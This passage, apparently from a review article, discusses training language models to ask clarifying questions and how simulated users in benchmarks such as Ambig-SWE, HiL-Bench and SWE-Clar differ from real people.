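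This training alone did little to encourage questions, probably because the reward favored guessing. The student earns 1 if its first reply solves the problem, but only 0.7 if it solves the problem on the next turn. Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being right, and the teacher's response to either a wrong guess or a question is enough for the student to solve the problem. Guessing first then earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average, while asking first earns 0.7, because a wrong guess lowers the reward no more than a question does.

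Cook and colleagues therefore added a preliminary stage, *Q-priming*. They had the student model write useful questions while it could see the solution, replaced some of its wrong attempts with these questions, and trained it to imitate the resulting conversations. After this stage and the reinforcement learning that followed, the model made far fewer premature attempts on the problems that arrived in pieces and was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question. However, the simulated user supplied the next piece each turn whatever the model did, so waiting would have worked as well as asking.

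Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding good questions directly, using a version of their combined score. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Almost all this evidence on asking and training comes from simulated users, except for the study of people writing documents. Simulated users make experiments cheap and repeatable, but they are often unusually good at answering questions. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* had the complete bug report and knew which files needed changing, which a real user might not. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people.

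Incomplete bug reports from real people contained more code, error messages and unfinished thoughts than the shortened reports did. A real report may therefore give an agent more information but make it harder to notice what is missing.

Simulated users can be less helpful than people too. In *HiL-Bench*, the simulated user replied only "irrelevant question" when a question didn't match a prepared gap. A human colleague would probably explain what was unclear or mention the missing detail anyway. A model trained with such a user might learn to ask narrow questions when a broad one would work better with a person.

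A simulated user typically knows from the start what it is supposed to want, whereas many people find out what they want only when they see a draft. The freelance jobs behind *SWE-Clar* give some indication of how often this happens. Li and colleagues found that, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the original request first appeared in the first quarter of the real client's conversation, so about three in ten came later. Freelancers might have uncovered some of these earlier with better questions, but in other cases the client may not yet have had an answer. The simulated client had all the requirements from the beginning, so the benchmark can't show when an agent should stop asking and build something for the client to react to.
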